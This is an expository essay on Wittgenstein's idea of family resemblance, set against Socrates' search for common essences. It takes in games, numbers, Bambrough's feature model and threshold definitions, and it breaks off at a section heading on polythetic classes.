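# Family Resemblance and the Demand for a Common Essence: Wittgenstein's Argument and the Definition of Movements

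## What does it mean to ask for the essence of a thing?

In philosophy, family resemblance is a pattern of overlapping similarities among the members of a group, with no single feature that all of them must share. The Austrian-born philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) made the term famous when he rejected a much older idea, that things called by the same name must share a feature that explains why they are called that. The classic source for the older idea is a group of dialogues that Plato wrote in Athens in the fourth century BC. People still rely on this idea when they argue over what fascism or Romanticism "really" was.

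The main speaker in these dialogues is Plato's teacher Socrates, who asks confident people what some valuable thing is. Aristotle, a generation after Plato, thought only two things could fairly be credited to Socrates: inductive arguments and "defining the universal" (quoted in Benson, 2009, *Socratic Method*).

### The swarm of bees

In Plato's *Meno*, a visitor from Thessaly named Meno asks Socrates whether virtue comes by teaching, by practice or by nature. Socrates answers that he cannot say, because he does not know what virtue is. Meno thinks that is easy to explain. A man's virtue, he says, is to manage the affairs of his city, help his friends, harm his enemies and avoid harm himself. A woman's is to run the house well and obey her husband. Children, old men, free men and slaves all have virtues of their own.

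Socrates says he is in luck, because he was looking for one virtue and Meno has a whole swarm. He then compares virtues to bees. Bees come in many kinds and differ in size and beauty, but they do not differ as bees, so there must be something in which they are all alike. Virtues, in the same way, must have "one common character whereby they are virtues". The word "whereby" matters because Socrates wants the character that makes them virtues, not just any feature they all share.

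Meno agrees that health, size and strength are the same in a man and a woman. He hesitates about virtue, feeling that "we cease to be on the same ground". Socrates replies that nobody manages a city or a house well without justice and temperance, that children and old men need these qualities too, and that everyone is therefore good in the same way. But even if every good person needs justice and temperance, it does not follow that virtue consists in them. Socrates also never properly examines Meno's suspicion that some names work like "health" while others do not.

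Meno's next attempt, that virtue is the power to govern people, does not fit children or slaves, and Socrates makes him add that the governing must be just. Socrates then asks whether justice is virtue or *a* virtue. Roundness is a figure, but it is not what "figure" means, since there are other figures. Meno concedes the point and lists courage, temperance, wisdom and some others, so he again has many virtues instead of one. Socrates insists that the rule holds for everything. Round and straight are opposites, yet people call both of them figures, so he asks what the name covers in each. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, follows the Plato scholar Gregory Vlastos in calling this assumption the "single character principle": all the things that rightly bear a name share one character, which makes them what they are. Socrates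 illustrates the principle with bees and figures but never argues for it in his exchange with Meno.

### Why a common feature is not enough

Plato makes the demand stricter in *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is on his way to prosecute his own father for murder. A hired labourer had killed one of the family's slaves, and the father tied him up and left him in a ditch, where he died of hunger and cold while the father waited for religious advice from Athens. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro is certain that they are wrong, so Socrates asks him what holiness is.

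Euthyphro first defines holiness as what he himself is doing now. Socrates rejects this answer because many other acts are also holy. He wants "the essential aspect, by which all holy acts are holy", so that he can use it as a model for judging any act. Euthyphro then proposes that the holy is what is dear to the gods. This answer has the right form, but the gods of Greek myth quarrel, and an act that pleases Zeus may be hateful to Cronus, which would make it both holy and unholy. Euthyphro then amends his definition to say that the holy is what *all* the gods love.

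Suppose that this is true of every holy thing and of nothing else. Socrates still rejects it, and his argument runs as follows.

1. The gods love what is holy because it is holy. (Euthyphro agrees.)
2. A thing is god-beloved because the gods love it, just as a thing is a carried thing because someone carries it.
3. If "holy" and "god-beloved" named the same thing, one could swap them. Step 1 would then become "the gods love what is god-beloved because it is god-beloved", and step 2 would become "a thing is holy because the gods love it".
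4. Both results contradict what Euthyphro has already granted, so holiness and being god-beloved are different.

Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned only something that happens to holiness and has not told him its essence. A believer who thinks that the gods' love is what makes an act holy can reject step 1, and with it the argument, but the distinction between a common feature and an essence would still hold. A common feature is a feature that every member of a group has, whether or not it explains why they belong together. An essence is a feature, or set of features, that all and only the members have *and* that makes them members.

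### Conditions, extensions and borderline cases

Philosophers later turned Socrates' demand into a general account of concepts, which *The Classical Theory of Concepts* sets out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The stock example is "bachelor". A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to be a bachelor, such as being a man or being unmarried. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees that a thing is a bachelor. Being a man is not sufficient, because some men are married, but being an unmarried man is. "Unmarried" and "man" are each necessary and together sufficient. The extension of the word is everything it applies to, in this case all bachelors.

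We can test such a definition by looking for counterexamples, as Socrates does with Meno and Euthyphro. As a definition of "bachelor", "unmarried person" is too broad because it includes unmarried women, and "unmarried man under forty" is too narrow. The counterexamples can be imaginary, because a definition in this tradition is meant to hold for every possible bachelor. As far as anyone knows, the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys, and we can easily imagine an animal with only one of the two.

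Triangles are a harder case because no exception is possible. Every figure with three angles has three sides, and vice versa, yet the two descriptions differ in meaning even though they have the same extension. So a condition can be necessary and sufficient, and pass every test by counterexample, without answering Socrates' question to Euthyphro about whether it makes the thing what it is or merely always accompanies it.

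It is also unclear whether an essence belongs to a word or to the thing it names. In the seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished the nominal essence of gold, the idea people attach to the word (a yellow body of a certain weight, malleable and fusible), from its real essence, the hidden constitution of its parts on which its colour and weight depend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a dictionary-maker looks for the nominal kind and a chemist for the real kind, and "What is virtue?" could be either sort of question, depending on the asker's purpose. Wolfsdorf is firm that Socrates cares about virtue itself and not the meaning of a word. Arguments over movements often mix the two questions, with one person describing how historians use "Romanticism" while the other wants to know what, if anything, made the Romantics alike.

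Vagueness is different from lacking an essence, though people regularly confuse the two. A concept is vague when it has no sharp boundary, so that there are borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him more precisely would not settle the question. Vagueness also differs from ambiguity and generality. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean anyone's offspring or only a young one, but a speaker can clear that up by saying which is meant. The word is also general because it covers both boys and girls, but that alone creates no borderline cases. "Prime number" is general without being vague.

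A vague word can still have a good definition. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only those born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. Being born there is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney, yet a baby born at the edge of earshot is a borderline case. Some philosophers would accept only definitions that contain no vague terms and sort every possible case, but few definitions outside mathematics would meet that standard. So the fact that a movement has some doubtful members is not in itself evidence that it lacks an essence.

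### Geach's objection

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a mistake that scholars have since called the "Socratic fallacy." According to Geach, whose charge Wolfsdorf quotes in full, Socrates holds that anyone who knows they are applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it. Socrates also holds that examples are no use in finding out what the term means. Together, these views leave no way to reach a definition, because a person without the definition knows no examples, and examples would not lead to it anyway.

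Geach thought the first assumption was false. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", he wrote, and a set of examples can sometimes teach more than a formal definition. He added that people who agree on the examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to check examples. But people who agree on neither do not know whether they mean the same thing by the word, and he thought they would benefit from the discussion only by accident.

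Vlastos, Gerasimos Santas, John Beversluis and others defend Socrates by narrowing his claim. They hold that he requires a definition only from experts, or only for disputed cases such as a son who prosecutes his father, so ordinary people can still recognise ordinary courage. The *Laches* seems to support them, since Socrates collects several kinds of brave conduct there and asks what they have in common. Wolfsdorf does not think the texts allow this reading. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates imagines a critic asking how he can tell whether *any* speech or action is beautiful when he does not know what beauty is, and nothing there restricts the question to hard cases. The dialogues also cast doubt on everyday examples. Most Greeks would have called it just to harm an enemy, but Socrates argues in the *Republic* that it never is. Other scholars have collected thirty-two passages in which Socrates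 seems to claim moral knowledge without a definition. Wolfsdorf accepts five of them as genuine, none from the dialogues that search for definitions.

The better reply accepts that Socrates means what he says about knowledge but denies that he commits a fallacy. Prior (1998) argues this in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, building on work by Myles Burnyeat and Terence Irwin. For Plato, to know something is to be able to explain it. One can begin with examples that one merely *believes* to be genuine, look for a criterion that fits most of them, and then use it to reject the ones that only seemed to belong. Anyone who sorts things into classes works like this. It requires a fair degree of confidence that some of the examples are sound, and that confidence becomes knowledge once one has the criterion.

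This seems right as a defence of looking for definitions, but it is less accurate as a portrait of Socrates. Wolfsdorf counts twenty-five proposed definitions across six dialogues and finds just one, the definition of courage in the *Laches*, where Socrates sets out a range of examples and asks what they share. The reply is also of limited use for defining movements, because it shows that the search for a common character can begin but not that it must succeed. The search also needs people who roughly agree about the examples, and those who argue about a contested movement often disagree about them.

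### Four things "coherent" can mean

When nobody can find the essence of a movement, someone usually concludes that the movement is incoherent or not really a thing. That conclusion can mean any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

It may be a claim about the name. A name can have a usable meaning without a sharp boundary, if people can apply it with reasonable agreement and understand one another when they do. In the lecture *Concepts without boundaries* (1990), the philosopher Mark Sainsbury argued that some concepts classify without setting boundaries, and that the philosophical tradition has attended only to those that do set them.

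One may also doubt whether the grouping explains or predicts anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a girl who learns that her cat has an extra membrane to protect its eyes can rightly expect the same of the neighbour's cat. The meaning of "things that weigh more than a kilogram" is clear enough, but she would learn almost nothing about the rest of them by examining one.

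A third complaint is that the doctrines contradict one another, so nobody could consistently believe them all. The last complaint, a historical one, is that the supposed movement is several separate things that someone later grouped under a single name, with no people, institutions or ideas connecting the earlier ones to the later ones.

An essence in Socrates' sense would go a long way towards a usable meaning, and probably towards an explanation too, but it would guarantee neither. Members of a sect might be members precisely because they hold two conflicting beliefs, and two groups that never heard of each other might share every defining belief.

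Democrats in the United States Senate of 1964 were easy to identify, and their party had a continuous history going back to the supporters of Andrew Jackson in the 1820s, but their doctrines on race were inconsistent. Some wanted a federal ban on segregation, and others had built careers on defending it. The party label was a good guide to whom a senator would back for majority leader, but a poor guide to how a senator would vote on the Civil Rights Act of that year. Democrats voted 46 to 21 in favour, but those from the former Confederate states voted 20 to 1 against, and the rest voted 45 to 1 for.

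## What did Wittgenstein argue about games, numbers and language?

Socrates assumed, without ever arguing for it, that things with one name share one character. Wittgenstein questioned this assumption in a few pages of *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death. The book is a series of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an unnamed objector. The discussion of family resemblance starts at §65, where the objector accuses Wittgenstein of taking "the easy way out" because he has talked about all sorts of "language-games" but has never said what the essence of language is.

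A language-game is a simple use of words together with the activity around it. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings the right stone. The objector asks what all such activities have in common that makes them language.

Wittgenstein had once struggled with this question himself. In his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), he looked for the general form of the proposition, meaning what all statements must have in common to be true or false. His short answer was "This is how things stand". In technical terms, he thought every possible proposition could be built from the simplest ones by repeating a single operation, which takes some propositions and denies them all. The operation turns "it is raining" and "it is cold" into "it is neither raining nor cold". Applying it again to that result gives "it is raining or cold,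 or both".

By §65 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein has given up the search for an essence of language. He accepts the charge that he has left it out, replying, "And this is true." He denies that everything we call language shares a single feature that leads us to use one word for it. These things are related in many different ways, he argues, and we call them all "language" because of those relationships.

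*Wittgenstein on family resemblance* (2010) argues that Wittgenstein's target was the belief that language must have an essence and that philosophers have to find it, not the old debate about whether a general word names something real that exists in many things at once. Many readers start at §66, where he introduces games, and take him to be entering that debate about universals. *Family resemblance and semantics* (2015) takes much the same view as the 2010 paper. Following the commentators Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, it treats family resemblance as an antidote to Wittgenstein's own early attempts to define words like "proposition".

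### Looking at games

Wittgenstein asks what is common to board games, card games, ball games, Olympic games and so on. He tells the reader to "look and see" whether they have anything in common, rather than assume that they *must* because they are all called games.

Wittgenstein begins with board games, which are related to each other in several ways. Card games share many features with them, but some are lost and others appear, and the same happens between card games and ball games. He then considers particular features, asking first whether all games are amusing and comparing chess with noughts and crosses. Patience has no competition between players because one person plays it alone. Ball games usually have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Games depend on skill and luck in different proportions, and skill at chess is very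 different from skill at tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses, where children dance in a circle and fall down, is still amusing but lacks most of the other features. Among all these games he finds "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing".

Sekiguchi, in *家族的類似性についての予備的考察* ("Preliminary Considerations on Family Resemblance"), points out that "don't think, but look!" is an instruction, not an argument. Trying half a dozen features cannot show that a seventh would fail, and philosophers have since proposed several definitions of "game". But Wittgenstein's opponent claims to know before looking that games share a feature, because they share a name. To answer this claim, Wittgenstein only needs to show that people can use the word easily without being able to say what the feature is. They may still find one, but the shared name does not guarantee that it exists.

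Wittgenstein's wording is also less careful in §66 than in §65. In §65 he denies only that some one common thing makes us use the same word. In §66 he says that we will not see anything common to all games, which is a stronger claim and easier to attack, since every game is, for example, an activity. Raatzsch, in *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, collects more such suggestions from commentators, including that every game is located in space and time, and thinks Wittgenstein would have dismissed most of them as empty. Even if they are not empty, these features do not make anything a game, because funerals and tax audits are also activities in space and time. Socrates wanted the character "whereby" the virtues are virtues, and the weaker claim in §65 is enough to challenge him.

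### Families and threads

Wittgenstein says in §67 that he can think of no better name for these similarities than "family resemblances", because build, facial features, eye colour, gait and temperament overlap among relatives in the same way. The American psychologist Lois Shawver illustrates this with four faces in her online commentary, *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Al and Bob the same smile, and Bob and Elmer the same ears. Jack and Elmer share none of these features, but Al and Bob connect them.

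Sekiguchi objects that the usual Japanese translation of "family" suggests parents and their children, when Wittgenstein must have meant a whole clan, including distant cousins. Chess and shogi, a similar Japanese game, might be siblings, while chess and baseball are distant cousins. Sekiguchi adds that a clan also suits Wittgenstein's purpose better because nobody can say exactly where it ends.

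Numbers are his other example. He suggests that we may call something a number because it is directly related to several things already called numbers, and so indirectly related to the others. We use the counting numbers to say how many things there are. Most fractions and negative numbers can't be used this way, but we can still order them by size along with the counting numbers. The complex numbers, which include a square root of −1, have no order of size that fits their arithmetic, but we can add and multiply them as we do the rest. Wittgenstein compares extending the concept of number to spinning a thread by twisting fibre on fibre. The thread's strength comes from the overlapping of many fibres, not from any one fibre running through its whole length.

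Even if all of these numbers can be added and multiplied, that does not explain why we call them numbers, because we can also add and multiply square tables of figures, called matrices, which mathematicians do not count as numbers. A critic might still say that addition and multiplication form a fibre running through the whole thread. Wittgenstein's analogy allows for this, since he denies only that the thread's strength lies in such a fibre.

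Wittgenstein also considers the objection that if every member of a family has the nose, the eyebrows or the walk, then they all share the property of having at least one of these features. Logicians call such an either-or combination a disjunction. He answers, "Now you are only playing with words", and says that one might as well claim that something runs through the whole thread, "namely the continuous overlapping of those fibres".

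He gives no further reason, but reasons are easy to supply. The members of any collection have a disjunction in common. For example, the Moon, a teaspoon and the Battle of Hastings share the property of being the Moon or a teaspoon or the Battle of Hastings. Also, we can write out the disjunction for games only once we know which activities are games, so it records how we have grouped them and cannot be the reason for grouping them. The objector is right that all games have this property, but it is not an essence.

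In §68 the objector turns from features to kinds and proposes defining "number" as the sum of its sub-concepts, so that a number is anything that is a cardinal number, a rational number, a real number and so on. Wittgenstein agrees that we could use the word this way, but we do not have to close the list. Someone who had closed it in 1840 would have left out quaternions, the four-part numbers that the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton devised in 1843.

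### Stand roughly there

Wittgenstein continues that nobody can say exactly where the concept of a game ends, because nobody has drawn a boundary. The objector worries that the use of the word is then "unregulated". Wittgenstein replies that rules do not cover every use of the word, but tennis is still a game with rules even though no rule limits how high a player may throw the ball.

We can draw a boundary around a concept when we need one, but the concept is usable without it. People measured distances in paces long before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. The definition is useful when a measurement has to be repeatable. If someone objects that the pace was not an exact measure before then, Wittgenstein lets them call it inexact, but adds that they still owe him a definition of exactness.

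Wittgenstein gives another case in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. Bertrand Russell had treated a wish as a kind of hunger, and what we wish for as whatever relieves it. On that account, if a pear satisfies me, I cannot have been wishing for an apple, yet people sometimes say that they wished for one thing and were satisfied by another. Wittgenstein thinks that we are free to draw a sharp boundary around "wishing" wherever we like, but that it will never quite match the word's ordinary use, which has no sharp boundary. Similarly, he says in §76 that if someone drew a precise line around games, he could not accept it as the one he had always had in mind, because he had not had one in mind. The new concept would be related to his own but not the same. In the same way, an editor may define Romanticism by a pair of dates to decide which poets go into an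 anthology, without having discovered what the word meant all along.

The German logician Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area and said that an area with vague boundaries was not really an area. Wittgenstein takes this to mean that we cannot do anything with it, and replies in §71 with an example. He imagines standing with someone in a city square, pointing to a spot and saying, "Stand roughly there". The instruction works even though he has drawn no line around the spot. He also points out that a blurred photograph is still a picture of a person, and is sometimes exactly the picture we need. In §88 he imagines replacing the gesture with a chalk line, and remarks that the line would itself have a breadth. How exact we need to be depends on what we are doing, and a joiner doesn't need the width of a table to the nearest thousandth of an inch.

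This answers the charge that vague concepts are useless, but Frege had another objection to them. He wanted a concept to determine, for every object, whether the object falls under it, since otherwise the logical law that a thing either has a property or lacks it would not always hold. "Stand roughly there" does not determine whether a man at the edge of the spot has obeyed. Wittgenstein shows that we can usually get along without an answer, but not how logic should treat such cases.

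### Knowing what a game is

In §70, an objector says that if the concept of a game has no definite limits, you do not really know what you mean by "game". Wittgenstein asks in reply whether someone who says "The ground was quite covered with plants" does not know what he is talking about until he can define a plant. Geach later made the same point against Socrates.

Wittgenstein says we would explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that "this and similar things" are called games. He thinks this is a proper explanation and not second best to a definition, since a learner can misunderstand a definition too. The teacher expects the learner to use the examples in a certain way, not to spot a common feature that the teacher cannot put into words. Suppose someone asks me to show the children a game, and I teach them to gamble with dice. He can rightly say "I didn't mean that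 sort of game" even if the thought of excluding dice never crossed his mind when he asked.

Wittgenstein suggests in §75 that a person may completely express their knowledge of what a game is by describing various games, showing how to make up others by analogy, and saying that this or that would hardly count. He suggests that this knowledge is not an unspoken definition. He thinks it seems strange that someone could know a thing and not be able to say it if we have in mind something like the height of Mont Blanc, but less strange if we think of how a clarinet sounds.

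Ben-Yami (2015), in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, argues that Wittgenstein defended and used the kind of explanation that Meno and others had offered Socrates, such as Meno's list of virtues. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein complains that when Socrates asks what knowledge is, he does not accept a list of cases even as a preliminary answer. Wittgenstein thought that only the concrete cases could have helped.

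However, examples only work if people apply them to new cases in roughly the same way. People mostly do this with games, and the person who taught the children dice and the person who objected could clear up their misunderstanding in a sentence. But two people who disagree about whether Franco's Spain was fascist may agree on all the standard examples and still apply them differently to new cases, and more examples of the same kind will not help.

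Wittgenstein saw that some words are much harder to define than "game". In §77 he imagines someone who has to draw a sharp picture to match a blurred one. If the original contains a blurred red rectangle, several different sharp rectangles would do. But if its colours run into one another with no outline, a circle or a heart would do as well as a rectangle. The artist would have to say "Anything—and nothing—is right", and Wittgenstein thinks that anyone who looks for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this position. He recommends asking how we learned a word such as "good", and from what sort of examples. He says we would then see more easily that the word "must have a family of meanings". The "must" is odd, because a few pages earlier he had told his readers to look and see.

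### The craving for generality

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein blames a "craving for generality" for our conviction that there has to be a common feature. He traces this craving to several habits of thought. We treat the properties of things as if they were ingredients, so that beauty would be in all beautiful things as alcohol is in beer and wine, and we could in principle have it pure. We also imagine that a child who has learned the word "leaf" has acquired a general picture showing only what all leaves have in common. He connects this idea with a confusion between two meanings of "mental state", a state of a supposed mechanism in the mind and a conscious state such as toothache. Finally, philosophers admire the way science explains many phenomena by as few laws as possible and want to answer their own questions in the same way, a tendency Wittgenstein considered the real source of metaphysics.

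Wittgenstein also called the craving for generality a "contemptuous attitude towards the particular case". A mathematician might reject an account of number because it applies only to finite whole numbers. Wittgenstein asked why what finite and infinite numbers have in common should be more interesting than what distinguishes them. A book on apples is incomplete if it leaves out some kinds of apple, because the standard is the kinds that exist in nature. But a game like chess without pawns is a different game, not an incomplete form of chess. Similarly, he thought that leaving out the rest of arithmetic does not make the arithmetic of finite numbers incomplete.

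Wittgenstein gives the everyday example of waiting for a guest. From four until half past, A expects B to come to tea. A looks at the diary, puts out two cups, wonders whether B smokes, finds some cigarettes, and begins to feel impatient towards the end. All of this is "expecting B", but on another day expecting B might consist of quite different things. Wittgenstein says that no single feature is common to all such cases, though many features overlap. One may notice a particular feeling of tension and call that feeling "expectation". There is nothing wrong with doing so, but it is a different use of the word.

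Even if we crave a common essence, as Wittgenstein thought, there may still be one. Chemists looked for what makes gold gold and found it in the number of protons in its atoms. We can't tell in advance from his account of our habits whether a given word is more like "gold" or more like "game", so we have to follow his other advice and look at the cases.

### Where the idea came from

Wittgenstein did not coin the expression *Familienähnlichkeit* ("family resemblance"), which was already in use in German in the early nineteenth century. Arthur Schopenhauer applied it to the endlessly varied forms of plants in 1819. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote of a family resemblance among Indian, Greek and German philosophy, which he explained by the kinship of their languages. Sekiguchi considers both men possible sources but finds no direct evidence that Wittgenstein took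 the term from either. Wittgenstein did read both. *Wittgenstein and Spengler* quotes a list he wrote in 1931 of ten people who had influenced him, which includes Schopenhauer but not Nietzsche, though he had bought a volume of Nietzsche's works during the First World War.

The evidence for Oswald Spengler is better. His *The Decline of the West*, a German bestseller after the First World War, treated cultures as organisms that all grow and die in the same pattern. According to Losev's *Morpho-logical Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote in May 1930 that he was reading Spengler, and Spengler himself used "family resemblance" for the successive styles of a culture, such as Gothic and Baroque. Spengler is also on the 1931 list. Sekiguchi dates Wittgenstein's first known use of "family resemblance" to a manuscript entry about Spengler from 19 August that year.

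The entry applies the idea of family resemblance to periods of history. Wittgenstein suggests that Spengler would be easier to understand if he said that he was comparing cultural epochs to the lives of families. There is one kind of resemblance within a family and another between members of different families. Wittgenstein then warns against taking one case as a model and insisting that everything we compare with it must have the same features. He first connected this "must" with family resemblance while thinking about historians' generalisations, and later attacked it in his remarks on games.

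Francis Galton's influence is harder to judge. Galton, a Victorian scientist, exposed portraits of several people on one photographic plate to produce a composite face. The Philosophers' Magazine's *conference briefing the wittgenstein archive* reports that Wittgenstein made a composite of himself and his sisters, and that he later used Galton's technique in his *Lecture on Ethics* to illustrate what ethics is about. In the *Blue Book*, however, he mentions the photographs to illustrate the mistaken idea of a general picture that contains only what all leaves share. If Galton's composites helped him develop the idea of family resemblance, they did so partly by illustrating a view he rejected.

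Wittgenstein also acknowledged a debt to the poet and naturalist Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. His colleague Friedrich Waismann recorded him comparing his own work to Goethe's view that all the organs of a plant are transformed leaves. Goethe arranged the organs by their similarities, and Sekiguchi notes that Wittgenstein contrasted this with Darwin's hypothesis that species descend from a common ancestor. Wittgenstein wanted to arrange the uses of a word so that we could see the connections between them, not to give a history of how one use came from another.

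### How far the claim goes

The claim that all things with one name *must* have something in common covers every general word, so one good counterexample, such as "game", refutes it. The counterexample leaves open how many other words are like "game", and Wittgenstein's text contains many words that are not. In §72 he describes a learner who sees various pictures and hears that the colour in all of them is called "yellow ochre". The learner can look for the common colour and point to it. Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, quotes another manuscript in which Wittgenstein calls cardinal number a "rigorously circumscribed concept", in contrast to the open family of numbers in general.

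The British philosopher Renford Bambrough, an admirer of Wittgenstein, went further and claimed in 1960 that family resemblance solved the whole problem of universals. He argued that even "brother" cannot be fully explained by a definition, because we would then have to define "male" and "sibling", then the words in those definitions, and so on without end. Hommen replies that an endless series of definitions would still not allow us to call anything but a male sibling a brother. This seems right. The regress shows that explanation by definition has to stop somewhere, as Wittgenstein also believed, but it does not show that brothers are linked only by overlapping similarities. Commentators disagree about how many concepts Wittgenstein meant family resemblance to cover. Raatzsch lists three who extend it to all concepts, or at least to all of a very broad class, and six who do not.

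Sekiguchi's reading is even more modest, and denies that Wittgenstein was proposing a theory to replace essences. Sekiguchi argues that Wittgenstein was offering another way of looking at things, so that what had seemed necessary would become one possibility among others. On this reading, a particular group may still have an essence, and anyone who cites Wittgenstein to say that a movement *cannot* have one repeats the mistake he was trying to correct.

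Lacking a common feature also differs from being vague, although Wittgenstein moves from one to the other within a page. The word "Cockney", in its traditional sense of someone born within earshot of Bow Bells, is vague because some babies are born at the edge of earshot, but all Cockneys share the feature that makes them Cockneys. The reverse is true of the whole numbers divisible by at least two of 2, 3 and 5, such as 6, 10 and 15. None of the three divisors goes into every number in the group, and the numbers are united only by the sort of either-or property that Wittgenstein dismissed, yet it is always clear whether a number belongs.

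Raatzsch distinguishes both of these from openness, a concept's capacity to take in new cases unlike the old ones. For example, a club with a membership list has a sharp boundary on any given day, but even if all its members are retired sailors, it can vote next week to admit a dentist.

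## How can things form a group when no feature is common to them all?

Wittgenstein described the network of similarities among games without working out how such a network holds together. Bambrough supplied a simple model in 1960. He took five features, A to E, and imagined five objects, each of which lacks a different feature:

ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE

Suppose five objects each have a different four of the features A, B, C, D and E. Any two of them share three features. ABCD and ABCE, for example, share A, B and C. Any three share two features, any four share one, and all five share none. Bambrough thought it natural to give them all the same name.

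Suppose that ACDE disappears. The four remaining objects all have B, and someone who knew only those four might take B for their essence. Bambrough replied that B cannot be the reason they bear the name, since the name applies equally well to ACDE. He also claimed that even if a word had endless actual instances that all shared a feature, that feature would not be why they bear the name, because the name would also apply to possible instances without it. For example, if every solitary game died out, all the surviving games might be competitive. Competition would still not be what made them games, because patience would count as a game if somebody revived it.

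Raatzsch objects in *Philosophical Investigations 65ff* that the diagram cannot support this conclusion. He offers another group, PQRS, PQRT, PQST, PRST and PQRU, in which every object has P. We cannot tell from the letters whether the objects bear their name because of P. We know that B is not the reason in Bambrough's case only because he has told us that the name also covers an object without B. Raatzsch is right. A table of five bachelors and their hobbies could have the same pattern as a table of five left-handed golfers. We need to know how people use "bachelor" and "golfer" to tell that a bachelor must be unmarried but a golfer need not be left-handed.

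Hommen points out a further problem with the bolder claim. It assumes what Bambrough had to prove, that every general word could apply to something that lacks the feature its instances share. "Brother" seems to be an exception. A historian who finds that all the known Romantics prized the imagination therefore still has to establish whether people would have called a poet who did not prize it Romantic, and whether they would have been right.

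### Chains

Overlapping features can also form a chain:

ABCD, BCDE, CDEF, DEFG, EFGH

Neighbours in this chain share three features, as many as any two of Bambrough's objects. But each step drops one feature and adds another, so the fifth object has none of the first object's features. Wittgenstein's remarks fit both patterns. His thread is a chain, and so is a series of kinds of number in which the latest is related to the earliest only through those in between. Umberto Eco later used such a chain to explain how very different political groups could all count as fascist.

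We can learn more from a name when it covers a group like Bambrough's than when it covers a chain. Everything in Bambrough's group has at least four of the five features, but we may know almost nothing about a member of a chain until we find out where in the chain it stands. A chain can also continue for ever, while Bambrough's group has room for only one more combination of features, ABCDE.

### How many features are enough?

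That standard is a threshold definition, which admits anything with at least *m* of *n* listed features. Five features, each present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. One combination has all five features, five have exactly four, ten have three, ten have two, five have one and one has none. The number of combinations a threshold admits is the sum of the counts for *m* or more features.

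| Features required | Combinations admitted | Fewest features two members can share | Admitted combinations that include A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| At least four | 6 | 3 | 5 of 6 |
| At least three | 16 | 1 | 11 of 16 |
| At least two | 26 | 0 | 15 of 26 |
| At least one | 31 | 0 | 16 of 31 |

Small changes in the threshold make a large difference to the group. Requiring three features instead of four adds ten combinations to the original six. Any two members still share at least one feature, as ABC and CDE share C. In general, if members must have at least *m* of the *n* features on the list, any two share at least 2*m* − *n* of them whenever that number is above zero. If the threshold is half the list or lower, two members may have no listed features in common.

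Psychiatrists use a definition of this kind for major depression. The standard American manual lists nine symptoms, and a diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. Of the 512 possible combinations, 227 qualify, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share just one symptom.

A threshold definition states a necessary and sufficient condition without requiring all members to share any one of the listed features. Every member of Bambrough's group, and nothing outside it, has at least four of the five features. Socrates might ask whether this is the essence he was looking for. Wittgenstein would probably say that it is another either-or property and that we are playing with words. But it is a better candidate for an essence than "the Moon or a teaspoon or the Battle of Hastings", because we can use it to classify things that nobody has yet seen.

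Having enough features from a list counts as an essence only if it is what makes something a member of the group. If a college awards a certificate to anyone who passes four papers out of five, passing four is all it takes to earn one. The threshold of five symptoms for diagnosing depression is a practical line, and a patient with four may have the same illness as one with five. Games never had such a list, and anyone who wrote one now would be drawing a new boundary, which Wittgenstein allowed for special purposes.

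Counting also treats every feature as equally important, which people seldom do. Webb, in *Did Wittgenstein solve the problem of universals?*, gives the example of a British tax tribunal that had to decide whether Jaffa Cakes, small sponge discs topped with orange jelly and chocolate, were cakes or biscuits. Five points favoured cake: their ingredients, their texture, their thin batter, their substantial layer of sponge and the fact that they go hard when stale. Five others counted against it: their size, their packaging, their place in the supermarket, their appeal to children and the habit of eating them with the fingers. The chairman thought the only other consideration, the name, was very minor. He gave some points more weight than others and decided that Jaffa Cakes had enough of the characteristics of cakes to be cakes.

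Sometimes membership in a group depends on which combination of features a thing has. Garbacz (2013), in *Artefacts and Family Resemblance*, set out to define artefacts by five possible phases: design, production, use, service and disposal. No phase is common to all artefacts. A stone that someone finds and uses as an altar counts because of its use, and an unrealised plan counts because somebody designed it. If any one phase were enough, 31 combinations would qualify, but Garbacz removes ten of them. Seven are impossible because they involve using, servicing or disposing of something that was designed but never produced. Another two cover things that people only serviced, or only serviced and then disposed of. Garbacz argues that it makes no sense to speak of maintaining a thing that nobody designed, made or used. The tenth is disposal alone, since smashing a natural object does not turn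 it into an artefact.

This leaves 21 combinations. No minimum number of phases could have selected them, because use alone is enough, while design, use, service and disposal together, four of the five phases, are not. Garbacz also found that rival definitions of an artefact tend to treat one or two of these phases, such as production or use, as essential. All 21 combinations still have a feature in common, because each phase involves someone acting on purpose. Garbacz accepts, for instance, that ash is an artefact only if the person who lit the stove wanted ash. But purposeful action is not sufficient, as the smashed stone shows.

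### Polythetic classes in biology and anthropology

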